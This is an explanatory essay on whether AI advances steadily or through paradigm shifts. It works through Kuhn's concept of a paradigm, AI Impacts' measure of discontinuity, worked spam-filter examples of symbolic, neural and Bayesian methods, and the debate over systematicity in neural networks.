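# Steady progress or paradigm shifts in AI, and the dispute over symbolic, neural and Bayesian methods

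## What would count as steady progress, and what as a jump?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that can do what people do by thinking, such as proving a theorem, following a conversation or planning a journey. Researchers have worked on it since the 1950s without settling on a method. Some write down knowledge as symbols and rules, some train networks of simple units on examples, and some build on probability theory. They also disagree about whether progress builds up through small improvements or comes mainly from rare changes of method, with long periods of refinement in between. The answer affects whether there would be years of visible warning, or very little, before human-level AI (also called artificial general intelligence, or AGI), which could do nearly all the intellectual work people can do.

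Arguments on this subject tend to run three questions together:

- Which method works, or would work if people pursued it?
- How unevenly do improvements arrive: in many small steps, or in a few big ones?
- How soon will machines have a given ability?

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Smooth progress may still be fast, and a field that advances in leaps might wait forty years for the next one.

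Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, was quoted by Fortune in January (2026) as saying that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence. He expects "the next AI revolution" to come from systems that learn from video to predict the consequences of actions. However, a blog post by the software company Lokad reports his view that AGI will not be an event, meaning a moment when one system is so far ahead of everything else that it can take over. He commits to very little about dates. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation, he has no doubt that machines will match humans in all domains "at some point in the future".

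Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, combined the answers differently in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He wrote that progress comes largely from spending more on the existing kind of system, that the gains are mostly smooth, and that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things is most likely to appear in 2026 or 2027. Amodei and LeCun could agree that progress will be gradual and still disagree widely about what kind of system will produce it and when AI will reach that level.

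### Methods, training and scaling

The three traditions in AI match the three mathematical accounts of the mind that Princeton researcher Tom Griffiths traces in *The Laws of Thought*. *Frameworks of the Mind* (American Scientist, 2026) reviews the book.

Symbolic AI stores knowledge as explicit symbols and rules, and it reasons by manipulating them. An early example is the Logic Theorist, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote in the 1950s to prove theorems using the rules of formal logic.

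A neural network is a system of simple connected units that learns its connection strengths from examples instead of following rules someone wrote down. Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron, from the 1950s, learned to classify images by adjusting its own connections.

A Bayesian method represents uncertain beliefs as probabilities and uses Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, to revise them in light of evidence. It suits problems where the evidence is incomplete, such as deciding whether a mushroom is safe to eat.

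Neural networks dominate AI today and supply most of the vocabulary for describing its progress. To train a network, engineers feed it examples, measure how far its outputs are from the right answers, and adjust its parameters (the strengths of its connections) to reduce the error. In *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, the business scholar Vasant Dhar (2023) gives the example of a machine that uses the records of patients with and without pneumonia to find the relationships that best predict who has it. In older systems, people first had to choose features, such as "inflammation" in a scan, and extract them from the raw data. Deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, removes most of that work because the layers learn useful features directly from images, sound or text.

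A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and usually trained further to be useful. These models use the transformer, a network design from 2017 that estimates how each part of a passage depends on every other part. Dhar illustrates this with two sentences about a chicken that did not cross the road, one ending "because it was wet" and the other "because it was tired". "It" means the road in the first and the chicken in the second, and earlier methods could not tell the two meanings apart. A reasoning model is a language model trained further, largely by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward for good results), so that it writes out a long chain of working before it answers.

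Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Scaling means improving a model by using more compute, data and parameters without changing the method. In Amodei's made-up but realistic example, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of some set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points, so progress is smooth as long as spending keeps multiplying.

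In this picture, new ideas lower the cost of training. If an idea doubles the efficiency of training, the 40% model costs $5 million instead of $10 million. Amodei writes that every leading company regularly finds such savings, most of them around 1.2-fold, some around twofold and a very few around tenfold. On his illustrative curve, a 1.2-fold saving adds less than 2 points at a fixed budget, and a tenfold saving adds 20. Whether progress looks steady therefore depends partly on how much of it comes from many small savings rather than a single tenfold one, which might look like a jump.

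All of this depends on having a score. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 researchers in language processing. The older ones remembered a time before benchmarks, when people showed small demonstrations and the test of success was roughly "Oh my God it does that?" Scores became the standard test in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Benchmarks also become less useful as systems improve. One interviewee recalled that the field spent about 20 years getting better at labelling words by part of speech, whereas researchers now "solve" most new benchmarks within a few years or even months.

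A rising score is also weaker evidence of progress than it looks. In the Meaningness essay *How should we evaluate progress in AI?*, David Chapman, a former AI researcher, argues that beating last year's score is scientific progress only if someone finds out what caused the improvement. That takes many control experiments, which the field often skips. He attributes the problem to AI's conflicting standards, which come from science, engineering, mathematics, philosophy, design and spectacle.

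### What Kuhn meant by a paradigm shift

Thomas Kuhn, a physicist turned historian and philosopher of science, popularized the term "paradigm shift" with *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Thomas Kuhn*, he was arguing against the idea that science simply adds new truths to old ones.

Kuhn thought scientists mostly do "normal science", which he compared to solving puzzles. Someone doing a crossword expects it to have an answer and knows roughly what an answer looks like, and a paradigm gives scientists the same confidence. In the narrow sense, a paradigm is an exemplar, an admired achievement such as Newton's *Principia* that suggests new puzzles and ways to approach them, and sets the standard for a good solution. In the broad sense, it is everything a scientific community shares, including theories, instruments,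 techniques and values. Kuhn did not keep the two senses separate, and after Margaret Masterman criticised him for this, he named the broad one the "disciplinary matrix".

Some puzzles resist solution. Scientists ignore these anomalies or explain them away for as long as they can, and Kuhn thought they were right to, since normal science needs commitment to a paradigm. But if enough troublesome anomalies accumulate, scientists lose confidence in the paradigm and the field enters a crisis. A revolution happens when a rival paradigm replaces the old one.

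A Kuhnian revolution replaces one paradigm with another, so it is more than a period of faster progress. The new paradigm must solve most of the worrying anomalies and keep much of the old one's problem-solving power, but it may leave unexplained some things that scientists thought they had explained. The standards for judging theories also change, which is the core of what Kuhn called incommensurability, the lack of a common measure. In the seventeenth century, many people thought Newton's theory of gravity was defective because it had gravity acting at a distance with no underlying mechanism. After Newton's theory had become the model, people counted Coulomb's law of electrical attraction as better for resembling it.

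Kuhn meant this as an account of the natural sciences, as the academic publisher Routledge points out in its online guide to his book. In his account, a young field has no paradigm. Rival schools spend much of their energy arguing over fundamentals until one solves a shared problem so impressively that the others' followers join it. For much of its history, AI has looked more like such a field than like physics.

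AI researchers use "paradigm shift" far more freely than Kuhn did. Dhar stays fairly close to Kuhn, describing shifts from hand-written expert rules to machine learning, then to deep learning, then to large pre-trained models, each of which got past a bottleneck that had stalled the previous approach. Gururaja and colleagues gave their interviewees no definition, and many of them applied the term to changes of method that come along every few years, whereas Kuhn's cycles ran over decades or centuries. The pattern the interviewees described starts with a key paper. Researchers then rush to apply the new method as widely as they can ("land grab stuff", in one interviewee's words). When the easy gains run out, they turn to the method's flaws until there is another breakthrough.

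Several of those interviewees even counted prompting, the craft of wording requests to a model, as a paradigm shift, and *Quo Vadis, HCOMP?* (2025), a review of research on crowdsourcing, uses the term the same way. But most of the interviewees saw current work on prompts as a substitute for research that might make a fundamental difference, and several regarded it as lower-status work that exploits a known method. Amodei requires even less for a paradigm shift. He says the paradigm shifts when what companies are scaling "changes a bit" or when they add a new type of scaling, and he gives the reasoning model as an example.

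One writer may count deep learning as a paradigm shift, another the transformer and a third the reasoning model, so a claim about how often such shifts happen means little until the writer says which they mean. A usable definition for AI, which keeps the core of Kuhn's idea, is that a paradigm is a basic method, with its standard problems and tests of success, that most researchers in a field build on. Deep learning clearly meets this definition. Pre-trained transformers have a good claim to meet it too, at least within language research, where Gururaja and colleagues found that 46.7% of the papers in the field's main archive in 2021 cited a single such model, Google's BERT. Reasoning models look more like an extension, since their makers start from an ordinary pre-trained model and add a second stage of training.

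Measuring a jump requires a test that works both before and after it, but a real change of paradigm is when a test is most likely to stop working. This is a practical counterpart to incommensurability. According to Gururaja and colleagues, benchmark culture arrived with the move from symbolic to statistical methods, so there is often no single score that covers both periods. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reports an argument by Koch and Peterson that benchmarks also favour deep learning, whose scores rise reliably with scale, and that this partly explains why Bayesian networks and several other approaches faded so quickly after about 2014.

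### Discontinuities and changes of slope

Where a consistent measure does exist, there is a way to put a number on a jump. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes a measure well above what its past trend would lead one to expect. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* expresses the size in years:

size = (new value − last value) ÷ past yearly rate − years elapsed

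AI Impacts measures the size of a discontinuity in years. It works out how long the progress would have taken at the old rate, then subtracts the time it actually took. In its example, a measure that had been rising by 2 units a year goes from 600 to 800 units in five years. That rise would have taken 100 years at the old rate, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The group calls a discontinuity of at least ten years "substantial" and one of at least a hundred years "large". It also calls a discontinuity "robust" if the old trend was clear enough for the departure from it to mean much.

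Catching up does not count as a discontinuity, because expected progress is subtracted. If a measure stands still for a century and then makes all the expected progress at once, the discontinuity is zero. Any count that goes from zero to one makes infinitely many years of progress in a day, so AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* sets first appearances aside.

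Whether an advance counts as a jump can depend on the curve used for the past trend. Many technologies improve by a percentage each year rather than a fixed amount, so their progress has to be measured in ratios. If a measure doubles every two years, a 32-fold leap equals five doublings, or ten years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) found eleven discontinuities of ten years or more in the tonnage of Royal Navy battleships between 1637 and 1876 when it assumed linear or exponential growth. It found none when it assumed hyperbolic growth, which steepens faster than exponential growth.

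A change of slope is a lasting change in the rate of progress, with or without a jump in level. On the same test, a single 20-point step would be a jump in level, while a rise in the yearly rate from 2 points to 10 would be a change of slope.

| Year | Old trend | One-off jump | Change of slope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 44 | 44 | 44 |
| 1 | 46 | 64 | 54 |
| 2 | 48 | 66 | 64 |
| 3 | 50 | 68 | 74 |
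| 4 | 52 | 70 | 84 |

The jump puts the score nine years ahead of the old trend, and the lead stays at nine years. The change of slope never produces a ten-year discontinuity at any single point, but by year 4 the score is sixteen years ahead and the lead is still growing. The change of slope may well matter more to someone trying to prepare. It is also hard to recognise early, because a score of 54 in year 1 could be a small jump or the start of a faster trend. AI Impacts keeps the old trend after one surprising point. After two in a row, it starts a new trend at the third point.

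Some past advances combined a jump with a change of slope. In 1956 the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft raised the airspeed record by 19 years' worth of progress, and the record's average growth went from 16 to 129 miles per hour a year. In 1987 a new ceramic raised the highest temperature at which any material superconducts (carries current without resistance) by 140 years' worth of progress, and the yearly gain went from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin. A feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research would count as a change of slope. Each step would come only a little faster than the one before, so AI Impacts does not strictly count it as a discontinuity, though the distinction might not matter to people living through it if the loop ran fast enough.

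An invention can be a jump on one measure and unremarkable on another. Nuclear weapons brought about 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate in the energy released per unit weight of explosive. They were not clearly an advance in explosive power per dollar, though the evidence on that is thin. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 was about 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend in how many pounds of cotton one person could clean in a day, but AI Impacts doubts that it made a large difference to cost. With enough freedom in choosing the measure, a person can find a jump almost anywhere. AI Impacts gives the joke example of weekly seltzer deliveries to one researcher's street around the time her household found the cheapest shop.

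The same caution applies to changes of method. Many researchers date the start of the deep learning era to AlexNet, the neural network that won a major image-recognition contest in 2012. AI Impacts found that the share of images AlexNet labelled wrongly was not more than ten years ahead of the previous trend, although it based that trend on only two earlier years of contest results.

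## How do symbolic, neural and Bayesian systems work?

Spam filtering is a convenient example for comparing the three methods because all of them can do it and the arithmetic is simple. The task here is to decide whether a message containing the word "prize" is spam. The figures in this example are invented.

### Rules and search

In a symbolic filter, a person writes the knowledge down. The crudest version is a single rule: if a message contains "prize", it is spam. That would throw away a school's invitation to its prize-giving, so a programmer would probably write several rules that build on one another:

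1. If a message contains "prize", it offers a reward.
2. If the sender is not in the address book, the sender is a stranger.
3. If a message offers a reward and its sender is a stranger, it is spam.

A program can chain these rules in either direction. Forward chaining starts from the known facts, applies every rule whose conditions hold, adds the conclusions to the facts and repeats until nothing new follows. Backward chaining starts from the question "is this spam?", finds that rule 3 would answer it, turns the conditions of rule 3 into new questions and repeats until it reaches facts it can look up. Either way, the program can list the rules it used to reach its answer. But the rules can't express that a message is probably spam, and every exception needs another rule.

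When a program has thousands of rules, many may apply at each step, and it has to choose which to follow. If each step offers ten choices and the answer is six steps away, there are a million possible paths. Newell and Simon, in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), proposed that symbolic systems solve problems by heuristic search, which means generating candidate solutions in a sensible order and testing them. Their simplest example is the equation AX + B = CX + D. A crude program could try one number after another. A better one compares the equation with the target form, "X = something", and removes the differences without taking a wrong turn. It subtracts CX from both sides, then B, then divides by A − C. Chess is harder, because nobody has a procedure that generates only winning moves. Newell and Simon noted that some chess programs examined a million branches, while grandmasters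 seldom explored more than a hundred.

### Weighted sums and training

A neural filter contains no statement about prizes. The simplest one is a single unit with an input for each word, set to 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent. The unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and compares the total with a threshold, here zero:

z = (weight 1 × input 1) + (weight 2 × input 2) + bias

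If z is above zero, the output is 1, meaning spam. Otherwise it is 0. Rosenblatt's Perceptron finds the weights by correcting its mistakes. After each message it applies one update rule:

new weight = old weight + (correct answer − output) × input

The bias changes in the same way, as if its input were always 1. When the output is right, the bracket is zero and nothing changes. Starting with everything at zero, three messages are enough to train a filter on the words "prize" and "meeting":

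| Message contains | z | Output | Correct answer | New weights: "prize", "meeting", bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "prize" only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| "meeting" only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, −1, 0 |
| both words | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1, −1, 0 |

The final weights classify all three messages correctly. If any set of weights can separate the spam from the ordinary mail in the training examples, this rule will find one after a finite number of mistakes.

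Sometimes no such weights exist. Suppose messages containing only "prize" or only "invoice" are spam, while messages with both words or neither are ordinary. For a message with neither word to pass, the bias must be zero or less. For either word alone to trigger the filter, its weight plus the bias must be above zero. But then the sum of both weights and the bias must also be above zero, so the unit will wrongly reject messages with both words.

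A second layer solves the problem. One hidden unit (a unit between the inputs and the output) fires if at least one of the words is present, another fires if both are, and the output unit fires if the first hidden unit fires and the second does not. A person can set three units by hand, but not millions. The perceptron rule cannot train hidden units either, because it requires the correct answer for each unit, and the examples include correct answers only for the final output.

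Backpropagation solves this by calculating how much each weight contributed to the final error. It needs units whose output changes smoothly, so the threshold is replaced by the logistic function, p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any total into a number between 0 and 1. After each example, it works backwards from the output, using the chain rule of calculus to find how a small change in each weight would change the error. It then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

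Suppose a spam message has a single input of 1, which feeds one hidden unit with weight 0.5, which feeds the output unit with weight 1, with no biases. The hidden unit gives 0.62 and the output is 0.65, which is 0.35 below the target of 1. The output weight should rise in proportion to that error times the hidden unit's value, or 0.35 × 0.62 = 0.22. To find the hidden unit's share of the error, the procedure multiplies the error by the weight connecting the two units (1) and by the steepness of the hidden unit's logistic curve (0.62 × 0.38), which gives 0.08. If both weights rise by these amounts, the output for the same message goes from 0.65 to 0.69. The same method works for any number of layers. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) notes that this basic idea has hardly changed, even in networks with trillions of weights.

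### Bayes' rule

A Bayesian filter starts from how common things are. Suppose that 40% of incoming mail is spam, and that "prize" appears in 20% of spam and 1% of other mail. Out of 1,000 messages, 400 are spam, and 80 of those contain the word. Of the 600 ordinary messages, 6 contain it. So 80 of the 86 messages with "prize" are spam, or 93%. Bayes' rule is the general form of this calculation:

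P(spam given "prize") = P("prize" given spam) × P(spam) ÷ P("prize") = 0.20 × 0.40 ÷ 0.086 = 0.93

The 0.40 is the prior, the probability of spam before anyone reads the message, and the 0.93 is the posterior, the probability afterwards.

The same sum looks different in odds. The prior odds of spam are 0.4 to 0.6. The word is 20 times as common in spam as in other mail, so finding it multiplies the odds by 20. Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

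log-odds = ln(0.4 ÷ 0.6) + ln(20) = −0.41 + 3.00 = 2.59

The logistic function turns 2.59 back into 0.93. A single logistic neuron with a bias of −0.41 and a weight of 3.00 on "prize" does the same calculation. The absence of "prize" is weak evidence that a message is ordinary, so the neuron needs a slightly different bias and weight to be right about messages without the word as well. With a bias of −0.62 and a weight of 3.21, it gives 0.93 when the word is present and 0.35 when it is absent, the same answers as Bayes' rule.

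The neuron can learn those numbers by training on the 1,000 messages. Its weights stop changing when its outputs match the actual proportions of spam among messages with and without the word, which happens at −0.62 and 3.21. With a cut-off of 0.5, the neuron and the Bayesian filter give the same verdicts as the one-line symbolic rule. The three filters can therefore compute the same function, but the symbolic rule comes from a programmer's judgement, the neuron's weights come from correcting errors on examples, and the Bayesian filter's probabilities come from estimates of how often things happen.

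The difference matters when circumstances change. If spam falls from 40% of mail to 4%, a Bayesian changes the prior, and the probability that a message with "prize" is spam drops to 0.45. The rule keeps rejecting such messages until someone rewrites it, and the neuron keeps giving 0.93 until someone retrains it or adjusts its bias.

Each additional word adds a term to the log-odds. If "meeting" appears in 2% of spam and 10% of other mail, finding it alongside "prize" adds ln(0.2), or −1.61, and the probability of spam falls to 0.73. This assumes that, within spam and within ordinary mail, the presence of one word doesn't change the probability of the other. The assumption is false for words such as "prize" and "winner", which tend to appear together. A simple Bayesian filter still counts them as separate evidence, which makes it overconfident. A trained neuron can partly correct for the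 overlap by giving both words smaller weights.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network represents such dependencies explicitly in a diagram, with a node for each uncertain quantity and arrows showing which quantities depend directly on which. Each node has a table giving the probabilities of its possible values for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it.

Suppose the recipient may recently have entered a competition, with a probability of 10%. Spam contains "prize" 20% of the time whether or not they have. Ordinary mail contains it 9.1% of the time if they have entered one and 0.1% if they have not, which still averages 1%. "Spam" and "competition" each have an arrow to "prize", and the probability of any combination is:

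P(spam, competition, "prize") = P(spam) × P(competition) × P("prize" given spam and competition)

Seeing "prize" raises the probability of spam from 40% to 93%, as before. It also raises the probability that the recipient entered a competition from 10% to 16%. Adding the fact that they did enter one lowers the probability of spam to 59%, because there is now another explanation for the word. Adding instead the fact that they did not raises it to 99%. Likewise, if the message turns out to be spam, the probability that they entered a competition goes back to 10%. Statisticians call this "explaining away". A chain of if-then rules handles it badly, because the rule linking "prize" to spam would have to change with the information available about competitions.

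The diagram also saves much storage. A filter that checks for 20 words needs more than two million numbers to give the probability of every combination of words and spam status. If each word depends only on whether the message is spam, 41 numbers are enough. Adding arrows reduces the saving, and exact calculation can become impractically slow in a large, densely connected network.

### What each school claimed

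All three schools made claims about intelligence in general. Newell and Simon defined a physical symbol system as a machine that contains symbols, which are physical patterns, expressions built from those symbols, and processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. An expression can stand for an object, so that the machine can act on the object or take account of it, or for a process that the machine can carry out. The physical symbol system hypothesis is that such a system has the "necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Sufficient" means that any large enough symbol system can be organised to show general intelligence. "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence, including a person, will turn out on analysis to be a symbol system.

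Newell and Simon presented this as an empirical hypothesis that could be false, and compared it to the germ theory of disease. As evidence they cited two decades of working programs, the success of symbolic models of human problem-solving, and the lack of any rival theory as specific as a program. The lack of a rival was evidence only while it lasted. The "sufficient" half is also hard to test, because by their definition a general-purpose computer is more or less a symbol system, and every modern neural network runs on one. The hypothesis rules something out only if it means that the thinking itself consists of operations on symbols that stand for things, as in the three rules about prizes.

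Connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind with neural networks, denied that. Its leading text was *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), edited by David Rumelhart and James McClelland with their research group. The book's best-known demonstration was a network that learned to form regular and irregular English past tenses without storing any rule. Rumelhart had argued earlier that a single process could produce both behaviour that looks rule-governed and the exceptions to it. He and McClelland knew that one can build an ordinary computer out of threshold units, but did not think the mind works this way. *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, by Fodor and Pylyshyn, quotes them rejecting the view that an unlimited capacity for nested sentences is "of the essence of human computation". Their example was "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which people can barely follow.

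Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, proposed that the numbers in a neural network stand for features finer than the concepts people consciously use. A network might represent "coffee" as a pattern over many units, with no single unit for it, and the pattern would vary somewhat depending on whether the coffee is in a cup or a can. According to Chauvet (2018), in *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate*, Smolensky accepted that people consciously follow rules put into words, for instance in science, but denied that intuition works that way.

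The computer scientist Judea Pearl made the Bayesian claim in *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988). Many rule-based systems of the time handled uncertainty by attaching a number to each rule, as in "if 'prize', then spam, with certainty 0.93". Pearl argued that this goes wrong because a rule fires regardless of the system's other information, so the system cannot withdraw the conclusion when another explanation turns up. Probability theory handles such cases correctly, and Pearl's Bayesian networks made the calculations practical for many problems. He also thought that people store knowledge largely as judgements about what is relevant to what, which the arrows in a Bayesian network record.

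Pearl's claim is compatible with either Newell and Simon's or the connectionists', since a Bayesian network has named nodes like a symbolic system and numerical strengths like a neural one. Those two claims conflict with each other, and the resulting dispute is still going on.

### The systematicity argument

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that connectionism could not explain why any English speaker who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". They called this basic property of thought systematicity. They contrasted it with learning a language from a phrase book, where a traveller can memorise the phrase for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" without knowing how to say that it is raining.

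Their argument runs as follows:

1. Human abilities to think and understand come in related groups. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can think that the girl loves John.
2. A symbolic theory explains this. Both thoughts contain the same parts, put together by the same rule, so a mind that can build one can build the other.
3. A connectionist theory does not explain it. A unit that stands for "John loves the girl" has no parts, whatever label the researcher gives it, so a network may have that unit and lack one for "the girl loves John".
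4. Connectionists could stipulate that every network in nature has both units or neither, but they would then need a mechanism that makes this so. The only known mechanism is a system of structured symbols.
5. So either connectionism is wrong about the mind, or it describes how the brain implements a symbolic system, much as electronics describes how a computer runs a program.

They made the same case about inference. A network might be able to conclude P from "P and Q and R" but not from "P and Q", a gap that people do not have.

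The argument is stronger than older ones based on the unlimited number of sentences people can understand. Nobody ever demonstrates an unlimited ability, so Rumelhart and McClelland could dismiss it as an idealisation. It is much harder to deny that people who understand one of the sentences about John understand the other. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, stress that the argument does not rule out systematic behaviour in networks. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought a network could behave systematically by implementing a symbolic system. They were asking for an explanation of why unsystematic minds do not exist.

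Smolensky's reply was a way to give a network structured representations without storing separate symbols. Let the pattern (1, 0) stand for John and (0, 1) for the girl. Adding them gives (1, 1) whoever loves whom, so the order is lost. Smolensky multiplied each pattern by another that stands for its role in the sentence, an operation called a tensor product. If the role of lover is (1, 0) and the role of loved one is (0, 1), each product is a two-by-two grid of numbers, and adding the grids gives a different result for each sentence:

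| | Lover | Loved one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "John loves the girl": first number | 1 | 0 |
| "John loves the girl": second number | 0 | 1 |
| "The girl loves John": first number | 0 | 1 |
| "The girl loves John": second number | 1 | 0 |

Reading down the "lover" column gives (1, 0), or John, for the first sentence and (0, 1), or the girl, for the second. The method also works when each pattern is spread over hundreds of units. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) cites it as proof that a network can hold symbolic structures without losing information, which refutes any claim that networks cannot represent structure.

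Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin answered in 1990 that such a representation does not actually contain its parts. The word "John" is physically present in a written sentence and can affect what happens next, whereas the grid contains only sums from which someone could recover John. They added that networks don't have to use this scheme. The philosopher David Chalmers objected in 1993 that if Fodor and Pylyshyn's original argument showed that no network could have structured representations, it would also rule out networks that implement symbolic systems, which Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed. Smolensky later said that the exchange persuaded neither side, according to a blog post, *Classicism, Connectionistm, and The Harmonic Mind*.

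The replies weaken step 3 of the argument but do not refute step 4. Smolensky showed that networks can be systematic, but Goodale and Mascarenhas point out that he agreed it takes ingenuity to get from a network what a symbolic system provides automatically. The practical question for AI developers is whether training can supply that ingenuity.

### Tests on new combinations

Since the late 2010s, researchers have tested whether neural networks can combine familiar parts in new ways by training them on some combinations and testing them on others. In the SCAN benchmark, a network must turn commands such as "walk twice" into actions. For its "add jump" test, the training data includes "jump" only on its own, and the network is then tested on commands such as "jump around right twice". In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023),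 an ordinary transformer got 99.27% of these commands wrong.

They then trained the same type of transformer with their own method, meta-learning for compositionality, which gives the network practice at learning new words. This reduced the error to 0.22%. For their main experiment, they generated 100,000 small artificial languages in which some words stood for coloured circles and others for operations such as "repeat three times". In each round, the network saw examples from one language and had to interpret new phrases in it. The meanings changed every round, so memorising them did not help.

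On a language new to the network, its best training run got every answer right when it gave its most probable response. When it sampled from its possible responses, it was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 80.7% for 25 people, and it made some of the same kinds of mistakes. Lake and Baroni concluded that they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. However, the network's error rate was 100% on SCAN commands that needed longer outputs than those in its training, and on new kinds of sentence structure in another benchmark.

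Goodale and Mascarenhas examined the most systematic version of the network and found many gaps. They kept the examples from Lake and Baroni's test language and generated 100 new phrases. The network interpreted 51 of them correctly under every assignment of words to meanings, 24 under only some and 25 under none. For one phrase, its accuracy ranged from 16% when yellow was the colour it had seen only in isolation to 62% when green was. It could learn a word for repeating something two to eight times, the range in its training, but not one or nine times. When they left fourfold repetition out of the training, it could not reliably handle that either.

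Fodor and Pylyshyn said to expect these gaps from a network. The comparison with people is incomplete, though, because nobody has tested people on the new phrases, and Lake and Baroni's participants also made mistakes on the original ones. The main limit, which Lake and Baroni had acknowledged, is that their method works only when a new task resembles the tasks the network practised on.

Large language models are trained on far more data. Griffiths and colleagues, who include Lake, argue that these models now combine ideas well enough to undermine the old argument that this requires symbols. Their examples include a proof, written as Shakespearean verse, that there are infinitely many primes. They also cite a finding that about 67% of the sentences produced by GPT-2, a small model from 2019, had a grammatical structure found nowhere in its training data. They accept that models still fall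 short of people, since a misspelling or a change of capital letters can still alter how a model responds to a dangerous request. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) takes the opposite view, and its subtitle denies that neural networks have human-like systematic compositionality.

In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) provide some of the clearest recent evidence on writing out intermediate steps. They trained a language model with about four billion parameters on five operations, such as reversing or rotating a string of symbols, then tested it on chains of operations. Some versions of the model wrote down the result of each step, and others gave only the final answer.

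| Training examples | Three steps, with working | Nine steps, with working | Three steps, without | Nine steps, without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single steps | 91.8% | 22.3% | 10.9% | 0.7% |
| Three steps | 99.3% | 79.3% | 75.9% | 5.1% |
| Three and five steps | 100.0% | 90.4% | 51.0% | 5.7% |

A model trained only on single steps could usually combine three of them if it wrote down its working, but almost never otherwise. Writing down the intermediate result turns a new problem into a series of familiar ones. The content of the working also matters. When Liang and colleagues removed the running list of remaining operations from it, average accuracy on seven-step chains fell from 85% to 68% in models trained on a mixture of chain lengths.

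Even with full working, practice on single steps did not carry over well to long chains. If each step had failed independently at the rate implied by the three-step result, accuracy on nine steps would have been about 77%, but it was 22%. Either the steps in long chains were harder for the model or errors came in clusters. Adding short chains to the training removed most of the problem. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) cites work showing that larger models trained on more data can generalise to new combinations if the training covers enough of the possibilities, and other work showing that coverage is not always enough.

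These experiments make it hard to argue that networks need built-in symbols to combine familiar parts in new ways. They also show that this ability comes in degrees and depends on the network's training, whereas a symbolic program has it by design. Fodor and Pylyshyn's question about the human mind is still open because, as *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) points out, it concerned the structure of mental representations, which test scores cannot settle. Griffiths and colleagues suggest using symbols to describe the problems that minds have to solve and networks to describe how minds solve them. On this view, Newell and Simon's hypothesis is a good account of the problems but a poor account of how minds solve them.

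## Why did the leading approach change between 1956 and 2012?

Philosophical arguments about symbols and networks had little effect on which method AI researchers used. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name, listed "neuron nets" as a topic, according to *Between the Booms*, a Communications of the ACM history of the field's lean years. Within about ten years symbolic AI had most of the money and prestige, and it kept them until the late 1980s. Several statistical methods then shared the lead for about twenty years, and neural networks took it after 2012.

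### The perceptron's limits

Frank Rosenblatt built his Mark I Perceptron in the late 1950s with money from the US Navy. Its 400 light sensors fed 512 intermediate units, which fed eight outputs. Training could change only the connections to the outputs. In 1958 the New York Times quoted Rosenblatt as saying the perceptron would be "the first device to think as the human brain", according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*.

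Rosenblatt's technical writing was more modest. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) found that he openly listed the perceptron's weaknesses. For example, a simple perceptron that had learned to recognise a square on the left of its field of view could not recognise one on the right, because it relied on overlap between images rather than on shape.

Another weakness was the one that defeats a single-unit spam filter when "prize" or "invoice" alone means spam but both together do not. Logicians call this function exclusive-or, or XOR. Researchers knew by 1961 that a single layer of adjustable weights could not compute it, and they also knew that a hidden unit would solve the problem. In Olazaran's example, one hidden unit is enough. Both inputs feed the output unit with a weight of 1, and the output unit fires if its total exceeds 0.5. The hidden unit fires only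 when both inputs are on, and then it subtracts 2:

| Inputs | From the inputs | From the hidden unit | Total | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

What researchers lacked was a reliable rule for training hidden units.

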